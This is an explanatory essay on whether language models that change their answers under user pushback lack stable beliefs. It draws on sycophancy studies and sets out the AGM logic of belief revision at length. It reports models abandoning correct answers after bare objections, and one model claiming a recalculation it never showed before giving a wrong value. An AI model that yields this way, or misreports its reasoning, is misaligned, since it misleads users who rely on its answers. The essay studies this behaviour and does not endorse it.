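# Does cross-turn inconsistency show that language models lack stable beliefs?

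## What it means for a model to change its answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that companies have trained further to hold a conversation. They often change their answers when a user disagrees. This behaviour is called cross-turn inconsistency, where a turn is one message in the conversation. It matters to anyone who relies on a chatbot's answers, and it bears on the philosophical question of whether language models believe anything. People who have beliefs also drop their answers, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes to avoid an argument, so a model dropping its answer at the first objection does not by itself show that it had no view to begin with.

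Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model correctly answers Canberra. The user replies, "No, it's Sydney." The model apologises and agrees that the capital is Sydney.

Suppose a model says that Australia's capital is Canberra, then switches to Sydney when the user disagrees. The most charitable reading is that the model has made a legitimate update, a change of answer that the evidence in the conversation supports. The user's remark is testimony, and people who correct others often know what they are talking about, so a speaker unsure of Australian geography might sensibly defer. The update could be legitimate even though the new answer is false, since good reasoning from misleading evidence can lead to a false conclusion. A less charitable reading is capitulation, where the user's disagreement influenced the model more than it should have as evidence, much as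 an employee might agree with a manager who has the date of a meeting wrong. The remaining possibility is absent belief, where no state of the system stays fixed enough to count as believing either answer. On this reading, the model produced a likely continuation of the text each time, and there is no further fact about what it thought.

The transcript fits all three. The apology doesn't help distinguish them, because a model would produce much the same sentence whether it had weighed the user's testimony or merely given way. *Who Flips?* (2026), a study of how models respond to counterarguments, found that replies which change the answer contain roughly six times as many phrases like "you are right" and "upon reconsideration" as replies which keep it. Those phrases show that the answer changed, but not why. They can also be misleading. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026)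 describe an arithmetic problem on which Claude Haiku 4.5 had worked through 54 rounds of a calculation and ended on the correct side of a threshold. When the user voiced a fairly confident contrary opinion, the model announced a recalculation but showed none, and gave a new, wrong value.

Knowing which answer is true helps somewhat more. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates "unsupported yielding", where a model leaves a correct answer after pushback that contains no new information, from "rational updating", where it leaves a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. The Canberra exchange looks like unsupported yielding, though "No, it's Sydney" may contain some new information. Both definitions combine whether the original answer was correct with whether the model received evidence, so they leave out cases where a model gives up a correct answer because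 of a convincing forgery, or adopts one only because the user kept insisting.

That message both rejects the model's answer and supplies another. In experiments on open models, Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separately varied what the user does (ask again, agree, object) and which answer, if any, the user names. The named answer had most of the effect. Supplying the correct answer repaired at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, likewise found that naming an answer raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the wording. So a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?", which offers no reason and no new fact, is a different test from the Canberra one. Neither result establishes whether the word "Sydney" works as evidence or as a mere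 suggestion.

### What passes from one turn to the next

A conversation with a model works differently from a conversation with a person, which affects what "changing an answer" can mean.

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the two stages of training that set them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of words of text. In post-training, developers adjust it on example conversations and then on responses that people have ranked, so that it favours the kind of reply people rate highly. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use, so nothing a user types about Sydney alters them.

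The text given to the model, its context window, changes during a conversation. The model uses that text to assign a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, distinguish the lasting weights from the activations, which are temporary patterns of internal activity while the model processes a particular text.

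Information usually passes from one turn to the next through the transcript. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tells developers that its programming interface is stateless by default, so they must send the full conversation with each request. When the user objects, the model therefore processes a text containing a question, the word "Canberra" in the assistant's place, and an objection, with no separate memory of having judged that the capital is Canberra. The model may not even have produced that word, since developers can write earlier assistant turns themselves, as Anthropic's *Messages examples* notes. Researchers often plant an answer this way and observe how the model responds. In some cases, more than the visible text carries over. Some models produce hidden reasoning before they reply, and in their tests of GPT-6 Astra, Huang and Zhang had to send an encrypted record of that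 reasoning back with each request.

An instance is a model together with the particular text in its context window, and one model can run many instances at once. While one instance agrees with a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney, thousands of others with the same weights may still be answering Canberra. It is therefore unclear whose mind would have changed. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers holds that a user talks to something tied to the conversation thread rather than to the model in the abstract.

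The same question can receive different answers even if no one objects to the first, because the software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. (A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens.) This randomness raises the suspicion that the model had no belief to begin with, whereas the ranking of responses in post-training raises the suspicion that it gave in to the user. Sycophancy is the tendency to abandon a correct answer because a user pushed back, not because of new evidence. Gupta and colleagues trace it to earlier findings that human raters, and the automated systems that learn from their ratings, favour agreeable answers over correct ones. Training that rewards agreement could easily produce a model that agrees about Sydney, but it does not follow that every agreement has this cause.

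### Four kinds of inconsistency

Critics who call language models inconsistent may mean any of several things. The simplest is disagreement between repeated samples, as when someone asks for Australia's capital in identical words in a hundred fresh conversations and gets Canberra ninety times and Sydney ten times.

A model can also give conflicting answers when a question is reworded, as when it names Canberra as the capital but Sydney as the seat of the federal government. To study this, researchers try to remove randomness by always taking the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) proposes giving the model *k* paraphrases of one question and scoring it by the share of replies that give the most common answer, so eight matching answers out of ten score 0.8. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which also used deterministic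 decoding, up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting answers, and rewording changed the answer from right to wrong or the reverse for up to 23% of questions. Some noise remains under greedy decoding because parallel hardware and rounding can still make identical requests produce different outputs (*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, 2026), but this seems unlikely to explain conflicts on this scale.

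The Canberra exchange shows inconsistency between turns. The model's words and actions would be inconsistent if it kept agreeing that the capital is Sydney but bought a ticket to Canberra when the user asked it to book a flight to the capital. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured words and actions separately, by asking models for their stance on an issue and by giving them tasks in which the choice of a software tool implied a stance. After debates with another model, Claude-4-Sonnet had changed 24.9% of its stated views and 40.0% of its choices.

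Only inconsistency between turns directly raises the question of revision. Revising a belief means starting with one, taking in something new, and deciding what to keep. The AGM theory, a formal account of rational belief change from 1985, sets conditions on how to do this. Between turns, one instance has an answer in front of it, receives an objection, and answers again, so we can ask whether it was right to change its mind. That question doesn't apply to repeated samples, because the instance that answers Sydney has never seen the other instance's answer of Canberra, and no information arrived in between. The same is true of rewordings put in separate conversations. A mismatch between words and actions concerns the system's state at one time, and a model can express a belief badly without having changed it. All of these inconsistencies still matter a good deal to whether a model has beliefs,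 and Millière and Buckner report the instability of outputs across prompts as a main challenge to the idea that it does.

### Why the spread of answers comes first

Interpreting that second answer requires knowing how the model would have answered anyway. Suppose it names Canberra in 70% of fresh conversations and Sydney in 30%. If the model ignored everything after the original question and drew a new answer, a conversation that began with Canberra would move to Sydney 30% of the time without any persuasion. Huang and Zhang call this baseline a memoryless redraw. Someone who observed a 30% flip rate after pushback and called it sycophancy would be mistaking random variation for an effect of the pushback.

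Real models are influenced by their earlier answers. On moral questions, Huang and Zhang found that models changed an answer already in the transcript far less often than they would if they drew a new answer without seeing the first. They therefore prefer to compare against the same transcript with the user's objection deleted and the request to answer again kept. The effect of the objection is the flip rate with it minus the flip rate without it.

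This control can provide evidence that an objection changed a model's answer, as well as evidence that the answer would have varied anyway. In one case, a narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged this acceptable in all 21 of its initial samples. It gave the same verdict again when the transcript contained no objection, but switched to "wrong" when the transcript included one sentence of contrary opinion. Twenty-one agreeing samples do not rule out the other verdict (they are compatible with it having a probability of up to 13%), but random variation is a poor explanation for the switch.

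A model can also change its answer by returning to the one it usually gives. When Huang and Zhang replayed transcripts containing a model's own less common answer, a user's opinion favoring the other answer raised the rate of switching by 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points in nine of ten models, and what the user's line said made little difference. Most of that increase came from models returning to their usual answer. If the model in the Canberra exchange nearly always said Sydney and had said Canberra by luck, its agreement with the user would have been very weak evidence of deference.

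Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, put a number on the spread. They asked each multiple-choice question 100 times, or 50 for GPT-5.4, before any pushback, and computed the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of samples choosing answer a. Unanimous answers give H = 0, a 70/30 split gives about 0.88 bits, and an even split between two answers gives 1. They then suggested a new, wrong option. On business questions GPT-5.4 switched to it 13.9% of the time where its samples had been unanimous and 29.9% of the time where they had not. For Llama 3.3 70B on economics questions the figures were 7.0% and 77.2%. A single average would have hidden the difference. Guo and colleagues call switching at H = 0 "pure sycophancy", which goes a little far, since a speaker who always gives the same answer might still have reason to take a correction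 seriously. What does seem damning is a model whose willingness to switch does not depend on its certainty at all. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) calls this compliance, and found it in several models. When the sentence "I think the answer is X" accompanied the question, models rarely followed it on their firmest answers; when the same sentence came as a reply to the model's answer, OLMo-2, an open model, abandoned every one of them.

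One run per question can also make a model look more stable than it is. Gupta and colleagues observe that a model that gives way in 20% of samples will appear never to give way under greedy decoding, because its most probable reply is still to hold firm. They drew 20 samples per question for this reason. Geng and colleagues likewise define a belief shift as a change in the distribution of answers to a question once some context is added, from p(y | x) to p(y | x, c). If the probability of "Canberra" falls from 0.98 to 0.2 after the user objects, that counts as a belief shift whether the model updated, capitulated or believed nothing, so "belief" in this definition is shorthand for what one can observe.

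### Belief and credence

In philosophy, a belief is the attitude we have when we regard something as true, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) define it in *Belief*. It requires no conviction or reflection, and their examples include the belief that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Philosophers usually explain this number in terms of betting. For example, someone who would pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a restaurant is open, and nothing otherwise, has a credence of 0.75 that it is open.

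A model's credence can change without changing its answer. If its credence that Canberra is Australia's capital fell from 0.95 to 0.6 after the user objected, a model reporting its best guess would still answer Canberra, and a count of changed answers would miss the update. A credence also differs from a sampling frequency. Someone 70% confident in Canberra who has to name one city should name Canberra every time, not seven times in ten. Millière and Buckner report further problems with each obvious way of measuring a model's credence. A confidence figure that the model states is itself randomly sampled, the frequency of an answer depends on a temperature that the user can set, and the probability of the string "Canberra" is not the probability that Canberra is the capital. In Tran's experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the model's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, while the likelihood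 of its answer text often rose on the same turns.

Philosophers also disagree about what a belief is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) sets out the main accounts. Representationalists hold that believing something means having a representation with that content stored in the mind, ready for use in reasoning and planning. Dispositionalists hold that it means being disposed to act and react as though the thing were true, regardless of the internal mechanism. Interpretationists hold that a system believes whatever we must attribute to it to make the best sense of its behaviour.

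On each of these accounts, different evidence about the Canberra exchange matters. A representationalist will look inside the model, since a stored representation of Canberra as the capital could remain there however often the model apologises. For a dispositionalist, the model's readiness to give up Canberra with little prompting is part of the pattern of dispositions that matters, but not all of it. A Muscovite who privately thought Stalin's purges wrong in 1937 but kept quiet still had that belief, because of what he would have said in safer times. An interpretationist will ask which attribution best predicts the model's behaviour over many conversations. "It believes the capital is Canberra and tends to agree with users" might predict it well, but so might a different attribution. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationists, accept that two incompatible attributions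 can sometimes do equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is correct.

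## The logic of rational belief change

People who disagree about what a belief is can still agree on much about how beliefs ought to change. The AGM theory assumes that an agent has beliefs to revise. It is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who introduced it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) still calls it the "gold standard" in the area. The model is abstract and in places plainly idealised, but it makes precise what a reasonable change of belief from Canberra to Sydney would involve.

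### Belief sets and three ways to change them

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences. Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows logically from the sentences in A. A belief set, K, contains all the sentences an agent is committed to, including their logical consequences, so K = Cn(K). Under this definition, an agent who believes that Canberra is Australia's capital also believes that either Canberra or Paris is, and believes every logical truth, which no actual person or machine could do.

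The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose work in the 1970s supplied much of the framework, replied that a belief set records commitments, not performance. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to every theorem, though she will never think of most of them and may deny a few by mistake. Olsson, in *Knowledge and Inquiry*, counts this distinction among the four cornerstones of Levi's epistemology. A transcript records only performance. A model that affirms two sentences and denies something they jointly imply has failed to live up to its commitments, if it has any, which is different from having none. Levi's distinction doesn't settle whether a model has commitments. AGM takes such commitments as given, so it doesn't explain what makes a system committed to the claim that Canberra is Australia's capital.

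An agent can change a belief set in three ways. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing:

K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p})

This works well when p is compatible with K. When it isn't, the result is useless, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. The only inconsistent belief set is therefore the one that contains every sentence in the language.

Contraction, K÷p, removes the sentence p without adding its denial. Someone who learns that her almanac is full of errors might stop believing that Canberra is the capital without coming to believe that it isn't. She must also give up enough of her other beliefs that the rest no longer imply p.

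Revision, K\*p, takes in a new sentence and drops whatever must go to keep the belief set consistent. AGM builds it from the other two operations by the Levi identity:

K\*p = (K÷¬p)+p

To accept that Sydney is the capital, an agent first stops believing that it isn't, and then adds that it is.

Contraction is the hard part because there is usually more than one way to stop a set of beliefs from implying a given sentence. Alchourrón and colleagues used the term "remainders" for the largest subsets of K that do not imply the unwanted sentence. In their construction, partial meet contraction, the agent selects the best remainders and keeps only the sentences that every selected remainder contains.

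### The postulates

AGM does not prescribe a single correct revision. It lays down postulates that any rational revision should satisfy, and, as Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, emphasises, several different results can satisfy them all. The six basic ones are these:

| Postulate | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K\*p = Cn(K\*p) | The new belief set again includes all its logical consequences. |
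| Success | p ∈ K\*p | The agent believes the input. |
| Inclusion | K\*p ⊆ K+p | The agent adds nothing except the input and what follows from it together with the old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K\*p = K+p | If the input does not contradict K, the agent adds it and gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K\*p | An input that could be true never leaves the agent with a contradiction. |
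| Extensionality | If p ↔ q is a logical truth, then K\*p = K\*q | Logically equivalent inputs have the same effect, however the speaker words them. |

An operation satisfies all six postulates if and only if the Levi identity yields it from a partial meet contraction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006).

Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, points out that people who break these rules are no objection to AGM, since it is a theory of rational revision and they are revising irrationally. Likewise, a model that violates Consistency has revised badly, but we need further argument to conclude that it had no beliefs to revise.

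Two supplementary postulates deal with inputs that have two parts:

Superexpansion: K\*(p∧q) ⊆ (K\*p)+q

Subexpansion: If ¬q ∉ K\*p, then (K\*p)+q ⊆ K\*(p∧q)

Suppose an agent accepts p, and q is compatible with everything it then believes. Together the two postulates require that learning "p and q" at once has the same result as revising by p and then adding q. Camargo notes that they generalise Inclusion and Vacuity, which are the special cases where p is a logical truth. However, Parikh (1999) leaves them out in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages* because he sees no strong intuitive reason for them.

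### Spheres and entrenchment

Adam Grove gave the postulates a geometrical form in 1988. In this setting, a possible world is a complete and consistent description of how things might be. Each belief set corresponds to the set of worlds in which all its sentences are true, so an agent with few beliefs leaves many worlds open, while an agent with an opinion about everything leaves only one.

Larger and larger spheres surround the worlds that fit K, and worlds further out are less like what the agent believes. To revise by p, the agent finds the smallest sphere that contains a world where p is true. The p-worlds in that sphere determine the new belief set. Grove proved that revisions of this kind are exactly the ones that satisfy all eight postulates.

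The spheres also show why an agent should not literally give up as few beliefs as possible. An agent that kept one whole remainder when it gave up p would add just one world, in which p is false, to those it considers possible. If it then accepted ¬p, only that world would remain, and the agent would have an opinion on every question its language could express. This is unreasonable, because learning that Canberra is not the capital should not settle unrelated questions, such as how many fish there are in Lake Burley Griffin.

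Gärdenfors proposed another way to guide contraction. Entrenchment is an ordering of beliefs by how reluctantly an agent gives them up when something has to go. Write p ≤ q when p is at most as entrenched as q, and p < q when it is less entrenched. His postulates are:

- Transitivity: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
- Dominance: if p implies q, then p ≤ q. An agent that gives up q has to give up p as well, so it cannot hold on to p more firmly.
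- Conjunctiveness: either p ≤ p∧q or q ≤ p∧q. Giving up "p and q" means giving up one of the two, so the conjunction is as firm as its weaker part.
- Minimality: if K is consistent, then p ∉ K if and only if p ≤ q for every q. Sentences the agent does not believe are at the bottom.
- Maximality: if q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth. Nothing else is at the top.

An entrenchment ordering determines what survives a contraction:

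q ∈ K÷p if and only if q ∈ K and either p < (p∨q) or p is a logical truth.

The test for keeping q compares p with "p or q" because "p or q" is logically equivalent to "if not p, then q". The agent keeps q if it holds this conditional more firmly than it holds p. This method and Grove's spheres yield the same revisions.

### The Canberra example in full

Let p be "Canberra is the capital", q "parliament sits in Canberra" and r "parliament sits in the capital". Since Australia has one capital and its parliament has one seat, q and r together imply p. AGM allows us to build implications like this into Cn. Suppose K contains only these three sentences and their consequences. Somebody tells the agent that Canberra is not the capital, and the agent accepts it.

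By the Levi identity, K\*¬p = (K÷p)+¬p, so the agent begins by contracting K by p. It can't keep both q and r, because they would bring p straight back. The entrenchment postulates give the same result:

1. The sentence (p∨q)∧(p∨r) is equivalent to p∨(q∧r). Since q∧r implies p, this is equivalent to p.
2. By Conjunctiveness, at least one of p∨q and p∨r is no more entrenched than their conjunction, and hence no more entrenched than p.
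3. By Dominance, each disjunction is at least as entrenched as p, because p implies both.
4. So at least one of them is exactly as entrenched as p. If it is p∨r, then p < (p∨r) is false and r goes. If it is p∨q, then q goes.

Which of them the agent gives up depends on the agent. Someone who has visited Parliament House will hold "parliament sits in Canberra, even if it isn't the capital" very firmly. She keeps q and gives up r, and adding ¬p then commits her to denying r. She now thinks Australia is like the Netherlands, where Amsterdam is the capital and parliament sits in The Hague. Someone who is surer that parliaments sit in capitals keeps r and concludes that parliament sits somewhere other than Canberra. If the two disjunctions are equally entrenched, the agent gives up both q and r but may still believe that one of them is true.

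The link between the sentences rules out any world where q and r are true and p is false. That leaves three kinds of world in which Canberra is not the capital: only q is true, only r is true, or neither is. In Grove's sphere model, the revision depends on which kind is closest to the current beliefs.

A model that agrees that the capital is Sydney and then says that parliament sits in Canberra may therefore be consistent. To find out, we would have to ask it whether parliament sits in the capital. If it says yes, its replies are inconsistent, because the last two imply that the capital is Canberra, not Sydney.

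Logic alone doesn't determine which of q and r to give up. Parikh imagines believing that the country of Saturnia is hot and the country of Urania is cold, and then discovering that their climates are very similar. One of the beliefs has to go, but AGM doesn't determine which. Gärdenfors thought that agents should hold on to beliefs with more explanatory power, such as laws of nature, and give up single facts first. That helps in some cases, but not obviously in this one. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) raises a practical version of the problem, which is that the theory needs an entrenchment ordering but provides little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. Whether anything inside a language model could serve as such an ordering is an empirical question.

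### How much the agent must keep

In *Belief Revision and Relevance*, Gärdenfors describes minimal change as a guiding idea of the theory, meaning that the agent gives up as few of its old beliefs as possible. The postulates require much less than this. Consider an agent that follows this rule:

K\*p = Cn({p}) if K implies ¬p, and K\*p = K+p otherwise.

When this agent receives an input that contradicts any of its beliefs, it forgets everything except the input. If it believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia and is told otherwise, it also loses its beliefs about tides, Napoleon and its own name.

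The rule satisfies all six basic postulates. When the input p is compatible with K, the agent adds it, as Vacuity requires. When p contradicts K, the agent believes only the consequences of p. This set is closed, contains p, is consistent if p is, and stays the same if we reword p. Inclusion holds trivially because K+p is then the whole language, which includes every set of sentences. Vacuity is the only basic postulate that requires the agent to keep its old beliefs, and it does not apply when p contradicts K. The supplementary postulates don't rule out this forgetting either. In Grove's picture, the forgetful agent has one sphere around K and treats all the worlds outside it as equally distant.

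Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, also noticed that the postulates do not fully enforce the aim of keeping as much as possible. They proposed adding a postulate under which the result of a contradictory input does not depend on K. If two people with very different beliefs both think that p is false, and both then accept p, they must end up with identical beliefs. Freund and Lehmann admit that this seems wrong at first sight, but argue that it is the right addition to AGM as it stands, and that AGM is probably the wrong framework for studying repeated revision.

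Parikh's repair seems much more natural. He proposes that learning about one subject should leave unrelated beliefs unchanged. If he believes only that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, and then meets Susan and finds she is not beautiful, he should still believe that Barbara is rich. It would be different if he had believed that Barbara made her money as the agent of Susan, a beautiful model.

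To make this precise, Parikh divides the language into vocabularies with no basic sentences in common. A belief set *splits* between vocabularies L₁ and L₂ if we can generate all of it from one sentence A in L₁ and one sentence B in L₂. He proves that every belief set has a unique finest splitting, so there is one best way to divide an agent's beliefs into separate subjects. His relevance condition, axiom P, is then:

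If K = Cn({A, B}), with A in L₁ and B in L₂, and the input p is in L₁, then K\*p = (Cn({A}) \*′ p)+B.

Here \*′ is revision within L₁. The agent revises its beliefs about the subject of the input and then adds back everything it believed about the other subject. If nothing in K connects capitals with tides, a correction about Canberra can't affect the agent's beliefs about tides.

The forgetting rule violates axiom P, and Parikh proves that some revisions satisfy both P and the six basic postulates. *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change* (Kourousias and Makinson, 2007) later extended his result about splittings to infinite sets of sentences. But P only stops the forgetting from spreading to other subjects. The procedure in Parikh's own proof still discards everything the agent believed about the affected subject, although he notes that we could use one that discards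 less. An agent could accept that Canberra is not the capital and needlessly give up both q and r while still satisfying P.

### Whether to accept the input

Success is the most controversial of the basic postulates. It requires an agent to believe whatever it receives as input, however absurd. Freund and Lehmann point out that this assumes the new information is more reliable than the beliefs it contradicts. They add that giving new information precedence is obviously not the right policy in every situation.

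One can defend Success by saying that revision starts only once the agent has accepted the input. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, think this is reasonable, but point out that the agent then has much to do before revision starts. They imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a very light novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. She probably won't give up her theory after a single trial, though she might after several. Observing something is different from accepting it, and her existing beliefs affect whether she accepts what she observes.

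They also suggest treating an unreliable sensor's reading, rather than the state of the world, as the thing observed. We can treat testimony the same way. When the user writes "No, it's Sydney", the agent can safely accept that the user said so, and then work out whether the user is likely to be right. Success is harmless on this approach, but the main problem is now deciding what the remark is evidence for.

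AGM in its original form can't distinguish a legitimate update from capitulation, because the difference lies in whether the agent should have accepted the input. If the input is "Sydney is the capital", an agent that accepts it at once and adjusts its other beliefs accordingly satisfies every AGM postulate. An agent that refused the input would violate the Success postulate.

Several later theories let the agent refuse. In credibility-limited revision, which Hansson, Fermé and colleagues developed in *Credibility Limited Revision* (2001), the agent first checks whether the input belongs to a set C of credible sentences:

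K∘p = K\*p if p ∈ C, and K∘p = K otherwise.

Instead of Success, this satisfies a weaker condition called relative success, under which the agent either believes the input or leaves its beliefs unchanged. Hansson and colleagues also consider conditions on C. It seems plausible that anything a credible sentence implies is also credible. But two sentences can each be credible without being credible together. An agent who knows little about Australian geography might accept that the capital is Sydney, or that it is Melbourne, but not both.

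Giving up Success creates a problem for Subexpansion. Suppose an agent won't accept that there is a living dinosaur in Australia, and has no opinion on whether a tree species from the age of the dinosaurs survives there. If someone tells it that Australia has both, it rejects the whole claim because it finds the dinosaur incredible. Subexpansion would still require it to believe that the tree species survives. To avoid this, Hansson and colleagues restrict Subexpansion to cases where the agent would accept the first part of the claim.

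We can describe the same kind of agent in terms of entrenchment by dropping Maximality. Some beliefs that are not logical truths can then be maximally entrenched, and the agent refuses any input that contradicts them. In Grove's picture, some worlds lie outside every sphere, and an input true only in those worlds has no effect.

In David Makinson's screened revision, a closely related approach, the agent has a set of core beliefs. It rejects any input that contradicts them and keeps all of them when it accepts other input. If "Canberra is the capital" is a core belief, testimony can't remove it, so the agent will resist a pushy user but also reject a genuine correction.

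Both methods accept or reject the input as a whole. Selective revision allows the agent to accept part of it:

K∘p = K\*f(p)

Here f turns the input into something the agent is willing to accept, normally a logical consequence of the input. If a user says that Sydney hosted the 2000 Olympics and is the capital of Australia, the agent can accept the claim about the Olympics and ignore the rest.

The three methods rely respectively on the set C, the core beliefs and the function f, none of which the logic provides. An agent that treated a claim as credible whenever its user repeated it three times would qualify as a credibility-limited reviser. To call this capitulation, we need a view about how much evidence repetition provides.

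### Getting a belief back

Contraction has postulates of its own. Five of them resemble the postulates for revision: the result is closed, it no longer implies the sentence the agent gave up (unless that is a logical truth), it contains nothing new, nothing changes if the agent did not believe the sentence anyway, and wording makes no difference. The sixth, Recovery, is the most debated postulate in the whole theory:

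K ⊆ (K÷p)+p

If an agent gives up a belief and then regains it, all its other original beliefs come back too. This often seems right. Suppose an agent stops believing that Canberra is the capital, without coming to believe that it isn't, and in the process also gives up its belief that parliament sits in the capital. If it later becomes convinced again that Canberra is the capital, we would expect its belief about parliament to return.

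The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case where Recovery seems wrong. A person reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel.

She therefore stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery now requires her to believe again in both the son and the daughter, with only a novel as evidence for them. This is because Recovery requires her to keep the sentence "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" throughout, although the novel was her only reason to believe it.

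Alternatives that drop Recovery have problems too. One of them, severe withdrawal, makes unrelated beliefs depend on each other. A scholar might believe that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, either giving up the first belief makes her lose the second, or giving up the second makes her lose the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes finding a plausible contraction for belief sets without Recovery as an open problem.

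The dispute has little effect on revision, however. To revise by p, an agent first gives up ¬p and then adds p. Recovery requires it to keep sentences of the form "if not p, then x" in the first step, but these all follow from p, so keeping them makes no difference once p is added.

Many of these difficulties come from treating every consequence of a belief as a belief in its own right. A belief base contains only the beliefs an agent holds independently, and the agent discards a derived belief when it loses its support. Suppose Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy, and that Ms. Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Their belief sets are the same. When they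 learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still believes that she will vote for it, and Bob concludes that she won't.

AGM can handle this case by giving Abe and Bob different entrenchment orderings. Either way, two agents can agree on everything and still respond differently to the same correction, so a model's answers before an objection do not determine how it ought to answer afterwards. Bases also handle contradiction better, because inconsistent bases can differ from one another, whereas an inconsistent belief set commits the agent to everything.

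### When the world has changed

Freund and Lehmann list another assumption of AGM, that the agent's information changes while the world stays the same. Researchers use the word "updating" for the case where the world itself has changed, and its logic is different. (A "legitimate update" of an answer can involve either.)

Suppose someone knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If she learns that there is a book, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If instead she learns that somebody has just put a book on the table, she should conclude nothing about the magazine, which may have been there all along. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proposed attaching times to sentences to distinguish the two cases.

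A user who writes "No, it's Sydney" implies that the model was wrong to say Canberra, but one who writes "They moved the capital to Sydney last month" does not, so a model that accepts the second claim has no reason to apologise. The model must still decide whether to believe the user, and *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) extends the selective and credibility-limited approaches to cover updates of this kind.

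### Revising more than once

Conversations often contain several objections, but the AGM postulates put few constraints on successive revisions. If q is compatible with what the agent believes after accepting p, then revising by p and then by q must give the same result as revising by "p and q". If q is incompatible with those beliefs, the postulates leave the result almost entirely unconstrained.

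*Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2020) repeats an example from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. We meet a woman who seems smart and rich, and we believe that she is both, without thinking that the two are related. Evidence then suggests that she is not smart, and we go on believing that she is rich. If that evidence turns out to be false and she is smart after all, AGM allows us to stop believing that she is rich, though surely we should still believe it.

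The trouble is that an agent needs an entrenchment ordering, or a system of spheres, to carry out a revision. AGM specifies the new belief set but not the new ordering, so the agent has no guidance for the next revision. Darwiche and Pearl proposed four further postulates. In these, K stands for a whole belief state, meaning the agent's beliefs together with its ordering, and the postulates constrain the beliefs that result:

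- DP1: if q implies p, then (K\*p)\*q = K\*q. If the later input implies the earlier one, the earlier one makes no difference to the final beliefs.
- DP2: if q implies ¬p, then (K\*p)\*q = K\*q. If the later input contradicts the earlier one, the agent ends up believing what it would have believed had it heard only the later one.
- DP3: if p ∈ K\*q, then p ∈ (K\*p)\*q. If the agent would believe p after learning q alone, it must also believe p after learning p and then q.
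- DP4: if ¬p ∉ K\*q, then ¬p ∉ (K\*p)\*q. If learning q alone would not make the agent reject p, learning p first must not change that.

If the woman turns out to be smart after all, DP2 requires us to hold the beliefs we would have had if nobody had ever questioned her intelligence, including the belief that she is rich.

The move from belief sets to belief states was necessary. Freund and Lehmann showed that DP2 contradicts the AGM postulates if we state it for belief sets. Friedman and Halpern give a further reason to keep track of the ordering. In AGM, learning something you already believe leaves your belief set unchanged. But suppose you believe that the museum and the café both open on Mondays, and are surer about the café. If you learn that they don't both open, you give up your belief about the museum. If a friend had first confirmed that the museum opens, your belief set would have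 stayed the same, but you might then have given up your belief about the café instead.

Lexicographic revision is one method that satisfies all four postulates. When the agent accepts p, it moves every p-world ahead of every ¬p-world and keeps the order within each group. Aravanis uses this method to model the training of simple neural networks with binary inputs and outputs. Training changes a network's weights rather than the text in a conversation.

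The Darwiche–Pearl postulates are influential but disputed, and DP2 can make an agent forget too much. Suppose an agent has no opinion about where the national mint is, then accepts a user's claim that the capital is Sydney and the mint is in Canberra. The user then takes back the part about Sydney. The retraction contradicts the original claim as a whole, so DP2 requires the agent to also forget what it learned about the mint. Aravanis and colleagues cite published counterexamples to all four postulates.

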